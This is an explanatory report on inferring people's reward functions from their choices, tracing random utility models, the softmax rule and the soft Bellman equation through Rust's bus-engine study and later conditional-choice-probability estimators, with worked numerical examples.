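# Inferring reward functions from boundedly rational, forward-looking human choices

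## Background: inferring preferences from noisy choices

Inferring a reward function from behaviour means using a person's choices to estimate a number for how good each option is to that person. Economists have developed methods for this under the name dynamic discrete choice, and machine-learning researchers under the name inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two fields' common aim as recovering people's preferences from their choices over time, assuming that people try to maximise some reward given their beliefs about what will follow. This is difficult because people look ahead and do not always choose the option that serves them best.

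Suppose a woman who works on the fifth floor takes the stairs although the lift is waiting. She may enjoy climbing stairs, or she may dislike it but do it for her health ten years from now. She may also have been thinking about a meeting and walked past the lift by mistake. An observer sees the same act in each case, but each explanation supports different conclusions about what she wants and different predictions about what she will do. For example, learning that climbing stairs does nothing for health would change her behaviour only if health was her reason.

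### Rewards, policies and foresight

The standard model of such a person is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states s (the situations she can be in), a set of actions a, transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) for the next state, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ. The reward measures how good the action is to her at that moment, ignoring later consequences. The discount factor, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on the next period relative to the present one, so γ = 0 means no foresight. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how she got there.

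Foresight enters through the choice-specific value, Q, which adds the discounted value of what she expects to follow to the reward she gets now:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the value to her of being in state s′ and continuing from there, and the sum is over all possible next states. Let the climb have a reward of −1 and the lift a reward of 0, and suppose that climbing today raises the value of tomorrow's state by 2. If γ is 0.9, Q is higher for the stairs than for the lift by −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. A colleague with no foresight who likes climbing, with a reward of 0.8, has the same difference in Q and will behave the same way. A third person has the first woman's rewards but a γ of 0.3. Her difference in Q is −0.4, so if she climbs the stairs she has made a mistake.

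A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Economists call these probabilities conditional choice probabilities and usually use "policy" to mean government measures such as taxes. With enough data, an analyst can estimate the policy directly by counting how often people take each action in each state. Machine-learning researchers call this imitation learning, and it doesn't require assuming that people choose well or have goals.

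Inferring rewards is useful for predicting choices under changed conditions and for judging welfare. There is little reason to do it when predicting the same people under the same conditions, since simply counting past choices assumes less. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past behaviour gave almost no direct evidence of what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated what Danish consumers want from cars and computed how the market would settle under other tax rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel leaves most citizens better off, raises total revenue from cars and cuts carbon dioxide emissions. Past choice frequencies alone could not have shown that most citizens would be better off, because they don't measure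 welfare.

Engineers want to infer rewards for a related reason, which is that a machine that has learned what people want can act sensibly in situations that no demonstration covered. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues (2024) used a model with 360 million parameters to infer travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

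### Random utility, from Thurstone to McFadden

In an MDP with a known reward, a perfect maximiser takes the same action every time she is in the same state, unless several actions are equally good. Seeing her take the lift even once would therefore refute any model in which the stairs are best. People are less consistent than this. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) cites a 1997 experiment in which 11 of 12 subjects chose differently when they were given the same set of options again. A usable model has to allow for some randomness, and the theory of how to do that began in psychology, with one-off choices that involve no foresight.

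Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that an observer who compares the same two handwriting samples several times will not always prefer the same one. Thurstone assumed that the observer's impression of each sample varies from one look to the next, following a normal distribution around a typical level, and that the observer picks whichever sample makes the better impression at the time. The proportion of wins then determines the distance between the typical levels. In Thurstone's simplest case, where the impressions of all samples are equally variable and do not affect one another, the distance is 1.41 times the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the proportion on a normal curve. A proportion of 76%, for example, corresponds to about 0.71 standard deviations, so the winning sample is about one unit above its rival. The unit, which is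 the standard deviation of the impressions of a single sample, is arbitrary, and so is the zero point, which Thurstone set at one of the samples.

In 1959, the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is available. This axiom restricts the choice probabilities directly, with no assumption about impressions. It follows that each option has a positive number v, and that people choose it with probability v divided by the sum of the v's of all available options. If the stairs have v = 3 and the lift has v = 1, she takes the stairs with probability 3/4. As Gul and colleagues note, multiplying every v by the same constant leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the choices determine the v's only up to a common multiple.

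The economist Daniel McFadden connected the two approaches in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 Berkeley working paper published in 1974. In his model, each person picks the option with the highest utility. Part of that utility depends on factors the analyst can record, such as the time and cost of a journey, and is the same for everyone with the same recorded characteristics. The rest varies between individuals, and the analyst treats it as a random shock. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the psychologists had regarded choice itself as random, while McFadden attributed the randomness to the analyst's missing information. Both interpretations can give the same choice probabilities. In his survey *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), McFadden points out that one person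 who draws a new utility function for each choice is formally equivalent to a population whose members have fixed but different utility functions.

Normal shocks, as in Thurstone's model, were awkward once there were several options. McFadden's survey judged the computation impractical beyond four. Luce's formula needs only a sum, and McFadden showed exactly when a model of utility plus shocks produces it: if the shocks are independent and share one distribution, that distribution has to be the Gumbel. (The survey calls it "Weibull", a name that now usually belongs to a different curve.)

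### From Gumbel shocks to the softmax rule

The derivation assumes that each option j has a total value of Qⱼ + εⱼ, where the shocks ε are independent and each falls below a number x with probability exp(−e^(−x/σ)). This is the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right. The noise scale σ sets its width. In a one-off choice, no later rewards follow, so Q is the reward.

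Now suppose that option 1 reaches a total of t. It wins if every rival's total is below t. Since the shocks are independent, the probability of that is a product with one factor, exp(−e^(−(t−Qⱼ)/σ)), for each rival. Multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents, so the product collapses into a single exponential in which the rivals appear only through the sum of their exp(Qⱼ/σ). Averaging over all the totals t that option 1 might reach leaves

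P(1) = exp(Q₁/σ) / Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ/σ)

where the sum covers all the options, including the first. This is the softmax rule, which economists call the logit. It is Luce's rule with v = exp(Q/σ), and John Rust extended it in 1987 to choices in which Q includes the future.

Suppose the stairs are better than the lift by 1. The woman takes the stairs on 73% of mornings at σ = 1, and on 98% at σ = 0.25. As σ approaches zero, her probability of choosing the better option approaches 100%, and as σ grows without limit, it approaches 50%. At any σ in between, she is more likely to choose the better option than the worse one, and she makes fewer mistakes when the difference between the options is larger.

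To infer preferences, the analyst runs the formula backwards. With two options it rearranges to

log(P(1)/P(2)) = (Q₁ − Q₂)/σ

If she takes the stairs on 73% of mornings, the left-hand side is 1. The stairs may be better by 1 with a noise scale of 1, or better by 10 with a noise scale of 10. However many mornings the analyst records, they can't tell from these data whether she cares a great deal and chooses erratically or cares little and chooses carefully.

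Analysts usually deal with this by setting σ to 1, which means measuring rewards in units of noise, much as Thurstone did. This convention doesn't affect ratios of rewards. If a traveller's estimated dislike is 0.2 per euro and 0.1 per minute, both figures depend on the unknown σ, but it cancels in their ratio, so a minute is worth 50 cents to her at any noise scale. The convention can mislead when someone compares the size of rewards between two people, or between a survey and a record of real purchases, because the noise may differ as well as the preferences.

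The same symbol can mean different things in economics and machine learning. Economists, including Rawat and Rust, write β for the discount factor, which is γ here. Machine-learning papers often write β for 1/σ, the rationality coefficient. A high β therefore describes a patient person in economics but a consistent one in those machine-learning papers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses σ for the inverse of the noise, so a large σ in its formulas means nearly perfect choice.

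### Red buses, blue buses

Under Luce's axiom, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on the other options available. An analyst can therefore estimate what distinguishes two options using only the people who chose one or the other. But the axiom fails badly when options resemble each other. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, and it is now usually illustrated with an example about buses.

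A commuter is indifferent between the train and a red bus and takes each half the time. The bus company adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. Under the softmax rule, the train and the red bus must remain equally likely, and the two buses must be equally likely, so each option gets a third and the train's share falls from a half. A real commuter who does not care about colour would still take the train half the time and split the rest between the buses.

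Using the formula to infer rewards from that real commuter's choices produces a false preference. Her frequencies are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the softmax rule fits them only if she values the train above either bus by σ log 2, or about 0.7σ. With ten buses in ten colours the gap grows to 2.3σ, although her tastes have not changed. The inferred reward therefore depends on how many versions of an option were on the list. This matters whenever some options are near-duplicates, such as driving routes that differ by one street.

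The fault lies in the assumption that the shocks are independent. Whatever unrecorded circumstance favours the red bus on a given day, such as rain on the walk to the station, favours the blue one too. Several remedies let related options share part of their shock:

- The nested logit sorts options into groups, so that the commuter in effect chooses between bus and train and then between buses.
- The mixed logit averages the softmax rule over a population with varying tastes. McFadden and Kenneth Train showed that it can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes, though it usually needs simulation to compute.
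- The attribute rule of Gul and colleagues has the person first pick an attribute, such as being a bus, and then an option that has it.

The first of these requires the analyst to know in advance which options belong together. Gul and colleagues object that the grouping depends on the chooser, since someone who cares about colour does not regard the two buses as duplicates, and they derive the attributes from the choices instead. Jerry Hausman and McFadden (1984) proposed a test of the axiom in which the analyst estimates the model on the full set of options and again on a subset. If the axiom holds, the two sets of estimates should not differ systematically.

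### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon's idea of imperfect choice was broader than the random mistakes discussed so far. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he proposed replacing the all-knowing "economic man" with a chooser whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* dates the term to Simon's writing of 1957 and notes that it now covers a wide range of departures from perfect rationality. In this report, the term means decision making limited by computation, attention, memory or knowledge, so that choices can fall short of the best available.

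The softmax rule can model such limits. Gul and colleagues interpret random choice as the behaviour of a consumer with limited attention or cognitive ability. But the rule describes a fairly mild limit, in which errors can favour any option and the person is still more likely to choose the best option than any other. Choice need not be random in Simon's own alternative, satisficing, where a person examines options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. Her choice depends on the order in which she looks, so if that order never changes, she can choose the same inferior option every day.

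Suppose a new employee would prefer the stairs to the lift if he knew about them, but they are behind an unmarked door and he has never noticed them. He takes the lift on 98 mornings out of 100, and on the other two a colleague leads him up the stairs. An analyst who applies the softmax rule to this record will conclude that he values the lift above the stairs by about 3.9σ. More data from another thousand mornings would make that estimate more precise, but its sign would still be wrong.

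## From 1987: choices that weigh future consequences

The softmax rule gives the probability of each action, given what every action is worth to the person. For someone who looks ahead, part of that worth depends on where the action leads, which in turn depends on choices she has yet to make. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) showed how to infer rewards in this situation, using the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he decided, for each bus, whether to keep its engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. A replacement cost thousands of dollars at once and saved money over the following years.

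Rust conceded that few people would care about Zurcher or bus engines themselves. But Zurcher should fit the model of a forward-looking maximiser if anyone does, because he had more than 20 years' experience and presumably wanted to keep his job. Laboratory subjects, by contrast, often have little time to learn and little reason to try.

### Zurcher's decisions

Zurcher gave Rust the maintenance records of 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs. Rust estimated his model on the 104 most recently bought buses, using 8,156 monthly decisions, of which only 60 were replacements.

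Zurcher replaced engines 57,600 miles earlier on average in the buses built from 1979 on than in those built in 1975, even though a replacement cost about $9,500 on the newer buses and $7,500 on the older ones. Someone trying to keep costs down would do this only if running costs rose faster on the newer buses as their engines aged. Rust had no figures for running costs at different mileages, so he had to infer them from Zurcher's decisions.

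Rust first considered a model in which only mileage matters. The best plan is then to replace every engine once it passes a certain mileage, but Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. An analyst could keep the plan and add random errors to it, but Rust considered this inconsistent, because the plan is best only for someone who will carry it out exactly, and the added errors imply that he won't. Rust assumed instead that Zurcher knew things about each bus that the records leave out, such as a driver's report on how it was running, and that he allowed for them in his planning. In this model Zurcher makes no mistakes, and his choices look random to the analyst only because the analyst lacks that information.

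The state in Rust's model is the mileage x since the last replacement, divided into 90 steps of 5,000 miles. The rewards are

r(x, keep) = −c(x)

r(x, replace) = −RC − c(0)

Here RC is the cost of a replacement and c(x) is the monthly running cost at mileage x. Running costs include maintenance, fuel, insurance, and whatever Zurcher thought breakdowns cost the company in lost passengers and goodwill. Adding the same amount to the cost of both actions would not change his choices, so those choices can show only how running costs rise with mileage. Rust therefore set c(0) to zero. In the version he reports in most detail, running costs rise linearly, with c(x) = 0.001θx and x counted in steps. That leaves RC and θ to infer.

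Across the 104 buses, an engine that Zurcher keeps has about a 35% chance each month of staying in the same step, about a 64% chance of moving up one step, and about a 1% chance of moving up two. After a replacement, the count restarts from zero.

### Three assumptions about the shocks

Rust modeled whatever Zurcher knew and he did not as random shocks. He assumed that these shocks are additive, conditionally independent, and Gumbel-distributed.

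With additive shocks, each action a has its own shock ε(a), and the total reward in a month is r(s,a) + ε(a). A very low shock to keeping the engine might represent a component that has just failed, and a very low shock to replacing it might represent full service bays. Such a shock cannot change how much mileage or money matters to the person. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models*, illustrate this restriction with retirement decisions. Some people may retire early because extra income matters little to them. If the analyst has no record of that attitude, an additive model cannot attribute their early retirement to it, and the estimate of how people feel about financial risk may be less accurate.

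Conditional independence makes two assumptions. The first is that next month's mileage depends only on the current mileage and the action, not on the current shocks. This rules out resting a bus because it is running badly. Rust knew that this was not strictly right, since the company moved its older buses to charter work and quieter routes. The second is that, given the current mileage, this month's shocks are independent of last month's. This rules out any unrecorded circumstance that lasts, such as a workshop that stays full for two months or a badly built bus. In studies of many people, it rules out lasting unrecorded differences between them, so two people in the same recorded state must have the same choice probabilities even if they have behaved differently for years.

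Ignoring lasting differences can distort the inferred rewards. Suppose half the engines in a fleet are sound and half are poor, and each month the manager has a 1% chance of replacing each sound engine and a 5% chance of replacing each poor one, whatever its mileage. The average monthly replacement rate starts at 3%. But the poor engines tend to be replaced sooner, so after three years the average among the remaining original engines is 1.7%. An analyst who assumes that all the engines are alike will conclude that running costs fall with mileage.

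Rust tested conditional independence by adding last month's decision to the model. If shocks don't persist, that decision should not help to predict this month's once the mileage is known. He found no strong evidence against the assumption for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15), but he did for the newer buses, which came from three manufacturers (p = 0.004). He suspected that lasting differences between buses were the reason. Aguirregabiria and Mira treat models with permanent unobserved differences as a departure from Rust's framework, and such models can be considerably harder to solve and estimate.

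The Gumbel assumption makes the shocks to different actions independent, with the same noise scale σ in every state. It therefore rules out choices that are noisier at high mileage than at low mileage, as well as shocks that similar actions share. The red and blue buses in the last example shared shocks, but Zurcher had only two actions, which were not near-duplicates. Larsen, Oswald and colleagues (2012), in *A test of the extreme value type I assumption*, could not reject Gumbel shocks in most specifications of the bus model. This is fairly weak support, because it is hard to infer the exact shape of a distribution from so few replacements. Rawat and Rust describe both the Gumbel assumption and conditional independence as restrictions that researchers accept to save computation, and they point to simulation methods that can relax them.

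### The soft Bellman equation

With these assumptions, the analyst can work out what a person who looks ahead will do. In state s, once she has seen the current shocks, she takes the action with the highest total, so the value of her position is

V(s,ε) = maxₐ [Q(s,a) + ε(a)]

Q is still the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state, V(s′). That value is now the average of V(s′,ε′) over next period's shocks, which she has not yet seen. Conditional independence lets Q depend only on s and a. Without it, today's shocks would help her forecast tomorrow's, and Q would have to depend on them too.

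The remaining task is to find that average. The probability that the highest total is below a number x is a product of Gumbel probabilities, which collapses as it did in the derivation of the softmax rule:

Πₐ exp(−e^(−(x−Q(s,a))/σ)) = exp(−e^(−(x−m)/σ)), where m = σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

The right-hand side is again a Gumbel distribution with the same width, shifted by m. An unshifted Gumbel shock has a mean of 0.577σ. Rust subtracts this constant from every shock so that the shocks average zero, and the average of the highest total is then exactly m:

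V(s) = σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

Putting this into the definition of Q gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) σ log Σₐ′ exp(Q(s′,a′)/σ)

The choice in each period now has the same form as a one-off choice with Gumbel shocks, except that Q includes expected future value. The choice probabilities π(a|s) therefore still follow the softmax rule. If actions don't affect the next state, future value adds the same amount to each action's Q and cancels out, leaving McFadden's model.

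"Soft" refers to the log-sum, which replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation. The log-sum is always larger than the maximum. With two equally good actions it is larger by 0.69σ, because the person sees the shocks before choosing and can take the action with the larger one. The difference disappears as σ approaches zero.

Q appears on both sides of the soft Bellman equation, so the analyst solves it by repeated substitution, starting with a guess for Q, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof that this works. If two guesses differ by at most d in every entry, their log-sums also differ by at most d, and discounting reduces the difference to at most γd. Each pass therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the equation has exactly one solution and the guesses approach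 it from any starting point.

### A machine with two states

A small example shows the calculation. A machine is either good or worn. If the owner keeps it this month, it will be worn next month, and if she replaces it, it will be good. Keeping it pays 0 when it is good and −1 when it is worn, and replacing it pays −2 in either state. With γ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the values satisfy

V(good) = log[exp(0 + 0.9 V(worn)) + exp(−2 + 0.9 V(good))]

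V(worn) = log[exp(−1 + 0.9 V(worn)) + exp(−2 + 0.9 V(good))]

Starting from zero, the first pass gives 0.13 and −0.69, and the second gives −0.37 and −1.05. After about 65 passes the values settle at −4.04 for good and −4.74 for worn. The rest follows directly:

| State | Q(keep) | Q(replace) | Difference | Probability of replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | −4.27 | −5.64 | 1.37 | 0.203 |
| Worn | −5.27 | −5.64 | 0.37 | 0.409 |

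An analyst who sees only these probabilities and assumes that the owner has no foresight would apply the static formula to the worn state and estimate the extra cost of replacing the machine rather than keeping it as log(0.591/0.409) = 0.37. The true extra cost is 1. The missing 0.63 is the discounted benefit of having a good machine next month, 0.9 × (4.74 − 4.04).

This error does not affect predictions as long as nothing changes. But suppose the factory will close at the end of the month, so that next month's machine is worth nothing to the owner. She now replaces a worn machine with probability 0.27, because only the immediate cost of 1 matters, while the myopic analyst still predicts 0.41.

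The example also shows that the source of the randomness affects choice probabilities when the owner looks ahead, though not in a one-off choice. In Rust's model the owner benefits from the shocks, because she picks the action they favour. An owner whose random choices were mistakes would get no such benefit. If she chose by the same softmax rule and correctly expected her own future mistakes, the value of a state would be the average of its Q's, weighted by her choice probabilities, instead of the log-sum. With the same rewards, her probability of replacing a worn machine would be 0.44 instead of 0.41.

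### Searching for the rewards

So far the rewards were known and the probabilities followed. To go the other way, Rust used maximum likelihood, which means choosing the rewards that make the recorded decisions most probable. Under his assumptions, the probability of one bus's history is a product over months:

Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) p(sₜ|sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁)

The p terms involve only mileage, so Rust could estimate them first by counting how far buses travelled in a month. The rewards enter through π. No formula gives π directly in terms of the rewards, because the soft Bellman equation stands in between and someone has to solve it numerically. Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm does this with one loop inside another:

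1. The outer loop proposes values for RC and θ.
2. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for those values, which gives Q and the choice probabilities at every mileage.
3. The outer loop computes the likelihood of Zurcher's decisions and proposes better values, until no small change improves it.

In the two-state machine example, suppose the records cover 1,000 months in each state, with 203 replacements of good machines and 409 of worn ones. The outer loop might first try a replacement cost of 3, with the other rewards at their true values. The inner loop then computes replacement probabilities of 0.096 and 0.225, which are too low, and the log-likelihood is −1,317. At a replacement cost of 2, the probabilities match the records and the log-likelihood rises to −1,181.

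For Zurcher's buses, the inner loop must find a value for each of the 90 mileage steps. Repeated substitution would be very slow, because Rust used a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 and each pass might remove only 0.01% of the error. He used a version of Newton's method instead, which took two iterations and about a minute on an IBM PC. One evaluation of the likelihood and its derivatives, using about 16,000 monthly observations, took four minutes. The inner loop becomes a serious burden when there are many more states, and since 1993 economists have developed estimators that avoid most of its computation.

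### The estimated costs

Rust estimated the model with γ = 0.9999 and again with γ = 0, which makes Zurcher myopic. RC and θ are in units of σ.

| Buses | γ | RC | θ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built 1979–83 | 0.9999 | 11.73 | 4.83 | −2,708.37 |
| Built 1979–83 | 0 | 8.30 | 109.90 | −2,710.75 |
| Built 1975 | 0.9999 | 10.08 | 2.29 | −3,304.16 |
| Built 1975 | 0 | 7.64 | 71.51 | −3,306.03 |
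| All 104 | 0.9999 | 9.76 | 2.63 | −6,055.25 |
| All 104 | 0 | 7.31 | 70.28 | −6,061.64 |

Zurcher's choices alone cannot determine σ, but Rust also knew what an engine replacement cost in dollars. For the newer buses, the replacement cost of $9,499 corresponds to 11.73 units, so σ is about $810. In the forward-looking model, the monthly running cost of a newer bus then rises by about $3.90 for every 5,000 miles, compared with $1.70 for the 1975 buses. (Rust's text gives $3.75 for the newer buses, slightly less than his printed estimates imply.) Zurcher seems to have believed that the newer buses' running costs rose more than twice as fast, which would explain why he replaced their engines sooner even though they were more expensive. The estimates are fairly imprecise, though. The standard error of θ for the newer buses is 1.79, more than a third of the estimate.

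The same conversion for the myopic model implies that a newer bus costs an extra $126 a month to run for every 5,000 miles. At 300,000 miles, it would cost about $7,500 a month more than a bus with a fresh engine, compared with about $235 more in the forward-looking model. A myopic manager ignores future savings, so the model can explain an engine replacement only if that month's running costs are close to the price of the replacement.

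### Was Zurcher looking ahead?

The forward-looking model fits better in every row of the table, though not by much. The standard test doubles the difference in log-likelihood and asks how often chance would produce a number that large if Zurcher were myopic. For the newer buses the p-value is 0.029, for the 1975 buses 0.053, and for all the buses together about 0.0004. (Rust's main table prints 0.0035 for the last of these, apparently a misprint.)

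Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found that the original program rounded mileages incorrectly after replacements. Correcting the error changed the estimated mileage probabilities slightly and left the p-values at 0.029, 0.052 and 0.0003. *Replications*, in the documentation of the open-source package econirl, also reports matching Rust's estimates for the 1975 buses to at least four significant figures.

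The smallest p-value calls for some caution because it comes from a model in which all the buses share the same costs, a hypothesis Rust firmly rejected. If each group has its own costs but Zurcher has a single discount factor, the two groups' test statistics add up to 8.5, giving a p-value of about 0.004.

All of these tests also assume that running costs rise in a straight line. When Rust allowed a cubic curve instead, the myopic model fitted the choices at all 104 buses about as well as the forward-looking one. When he allowed any curve, the two models fitted identically. The two-state machine shows why, because every discount factor γ fits its two replacement probabilities perfectly if the replacement cost is 1.37 + 0.70γ. A myopic owner with a cost of 1.37 therefore behaves exactly like the owner in the example, whose cost is 2. Rust and others later proved more generally that different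 reward functions can explain the same choices. This also helps to explain why Rust could not estimate Zurcher's discount factor precisely. Changing it from 0.9999 to 0.98 made almost no difference to the fit.

The better evidence that Zurcher looked ahead is therefore that a myopic model (γ = 0) implies an implausibly steep rise in running costs, as Rust himself argued. Zurcher told him that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage. Rust also showed Zurcher several curves for how the monthly probability of replacement might rise with mileage and asked which best described his own behaviour. Zurcher picked the ones from the forward-looking model with linear or square-root costs, which flatten out at 7 or 8% after 350,000 miles. In the myopic model, the probability climbs above 20% by 450,000 miles. Rust could not have settled this from the records, which contain very few engines with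 more than 300,000 miles.

Other researchers have tested for foresight without relying on the shape of a cost function. Lecture notes from Caltech describe tests of whether people respond now to information that affects them only later. Chevalier and Goolsbee (2005), for example, examined whether students' decisions to buy a textbook depend on the chance that a new edition will come out soon.

### Predicting a change in price

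Rust used the estimates to predict how many engines Zurcher would replace at other replacement prices. He could not estimate this from past data alone, because the price had hardly varied. The forward-looking and myopic models predict the same number of replacements at the actual price. The myopic model predicts more replacements than the forward-looking one at lower prices and fewer at higher prices.

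The two-state machine behaves the same way. If the cost of replacing it falls from 2 to 1, the owner's probability of replacing a worn machine rises from 0.41 to 0.61, while the myopic analyst predicts 0.65. The analyst misses that cheaper replacement also makes a worn machine less of a burden, because the owner can replace it cheaply next month. The advantage of having a good machine next month falls from 0.70 to 0.51, which removes part of her reason to replace the worn one now.

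## From 1993: estimating rewards from choice frequencies

Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation again for every set of rewards it tries. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, found a way to avoid most of that computation. People's choices carry information about the future values that Rust's inner loop computes. For instance, if an owner seldom replaces a machine, keeping it must be worth much more to her than replacing it, including the future rewards. An analyst can therefore estimate the choice probabilities by counting choices, then calculate values and rewards from them. Hotz and Miller used the method to study couples' decisions about contraception.

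### Inverting the choice probabilities

Under the softmax rule, the log-ratio formula for one-off choices still holds, except that Q now includes the future:

log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))/σ

Hotz and Miller proved that choice probabilities also determine the differences in Q under other shock distributions, although there is usually no simple formula for them.

The ratios leave the level of Q in each state open. To fix it, the analyst needs an anchor action, meaning an action a* whose reward she already knows in every state, because choices alone cannot supply this information. With σ = 1, the softmax rule implies that V(s) = Q(s,a*) − log π(a*|s). Writing out Q gives

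V(s) = r(s,a*) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a*) V(s′) − log π(a*|s)

The last term is the value of being free to take some other action, which is large when the person rarely takes the anchor. Only the V's are unknown, and they enter linearly, with one equation per state. The equations no longer contain the log-sum that made the soft Bellman equation hard to solve.

In the two-state machine example, the analyst now starts from the owner's replacement probabilities, 0.203 for a good machine and 0.409 for a worn one, and the known reward of −2 for replacing. As before, γ is 0.9, replacing leads to a good machine, and keeping leads to a worn one.

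1. For a good machine, V(good) = −2 + 0.9 V(good) + 1.595, where 1.595 is −log 0.203. Hence V(good) = −4.055.
2. For a worn machine, V(worn) = −2 + 0.9 × (−4.055) + 0.894 = −4.755.
3. In either state, Q(replace) = −2 + 0.9 × (−4.055) = −5.649.
4. The log ratios of keeping to replacing are 1.368 and 0.368, so Q(keep) is −4.281 for a good machine and −5.281 for a worn one.
5. Subtracting the discounted future, 0.9 × (−4.755), leaves rewards for keeping of 0.00 and −1.00.

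These are the rewards that generated the probabilities. The values differ slightly from the −4.04 and −4.74 of the forward calculation because step 1 divides by 1 − γ = 0.1, which magnifies rounding errors in the probabilities tenfold. This magnification does not affect the rewards, which depend only on the difference between the two values.

That difference can be calculated even more directly. Replacement leads to the same future from either state, so V(good) − V(worn) is log(0.409/0.203) = 0.70. Zurcher's engines have the same property, since a replacement always resets the mileage to zero. Economists call this finite dependence, and it can let the analyst avoid solving for the whole future.

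### Two steps for a reward with few parameters

The inversion produces a separate reward for every state and action, so each estimate rests on few observations. The standard error of the reward for keeping a good machine is about 0.14 with 1,000 months of records in each state, and about 0.6 with 50 months. Zurcher's records are much sparser, with 60 replacements spread over 90 mileage steps. In at least 30 of those steps the observed frequency of replacement is zero, so the inversion fails there because it needs the logarithm of that frequency.

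Economists therefore usually smooth the frequencies across similar states and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, r(s,a) = Σₖ θₖ fₖ(s,a). In Rust's linear model, the features are the mileage of an engine that Zurcher keeps and whether he replaces it. Q then splits into two parts:

Q(s,a) = Σₖ θₖ Rₖ(s,a) + E(s,a)

Rₖ(s,a) is the discounted total of feature k that the person can expect after taking action a, counting the present month. E(s,a) is the discounted total of the future shocks she will collect by choosing actions with favourable shocks. With Gumbel shocks, the shock to an action she chooses averages −σ log π(a|s), so the analyst can compute E from the choice probabilities. As Rawat and Rust explain, R and E depend on the estimated policy, not on θ. The analyst therefore has to solve only once the linear systems that give R and E, one for each feature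 and one for the shocks. Rust's linear model would need three systems of 90 equations. The second step is an ordinary logit estimation of θ.

For the machine, let RC be the cost of replacement and c the monthly cost of running a worn machine, with a good one costing nothing to run. Working out the totals under the observed policy gives the log odds of replacing:

Good: −0.844 RC + 0.449 c − 0.131 = −1.368

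Worn: −0.844 RC + 1.449 c − 0.131 = −0.368

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives c = 1, so RC = 2. The coefficient on RC is below 1 because replacing the machine now makes later replacements less frequent. The 0.449 is the discounted number of future worn-machine months that a replacement avoids. Replacing a worn machine also avoids one such month immediately.

### Repairing the noise in the first step

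Errors in the estimated frequencies carry over into R and E, so the two-step estimates are less precise than Rust's in ordinary-sized samples. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, warn that the bias can be substantial when the first step estimates the policy poorly.

Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira (2002), in *Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm*, dealt with this by repeating the two steps:

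1. Use the current choice probabilities to value the future for any given θ.
2. Find the θ that makes the recorded choices most probable, given those values.
3. Compute new choice probabilities from that θ with the softmax rule, and return to step 1.

"Swapping" refers to reversing the order of Rust's two loops, so that the search for θ happens inside each policy improvement. Economists call the function in step 2 a pseudo-likelihood because it treats estimated future values as exact.

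The procedure can give accurate results even when its first estimates are poor. Suppose the first step yields replacement probabilities of 0.25 and 0.35 instead of 0.203 and 0.409. If the analyst uses these wrong numbers to value the future, adds the true rewards and applies the softmax rule, she gets 0.203 and 0.409, correct to three decimals. The direct inversion, by contrast, would turn 0.25 and 0.35 into rewards for keeping of −0.60 and −1.08. The procedure is less sensitive to these errors because the owner's true policy is already the best one for her. Just as small steps near a hilltop hardly change one's height, small departures from that policy hardly change the value of either state.

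Aguirregabiria and Mira proved that, because of this property, noise in the first step does not make the estimate of θ less precise in large samples. In smaller samples, more rounds improve the estimate but take more computation. If the rounds converge, they reach the estimate Rust's algorithm would have found from the same choices. Rawat and Rust conclude that the iterated version is as precise as Rust's algorithm and faster, while the plain two-step version is faster still but less precise.

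### Too many states to list

All these methods work through a list of states. Adding ten variables with 20 values each to Rust's model would multiply its 90 states by about 10 trillion. Nobody could solve a system with one equation per state, and most states would never occur in the data. Hotz and Miller's approach also allows the analyst to simulate future histories instead of solving equations. But the simulation requires transition probabilities, which Kang points out become much harder to estimate as the number of variables grows. The required length of the simulated histories also grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10,000 months at Rust's discount factor.

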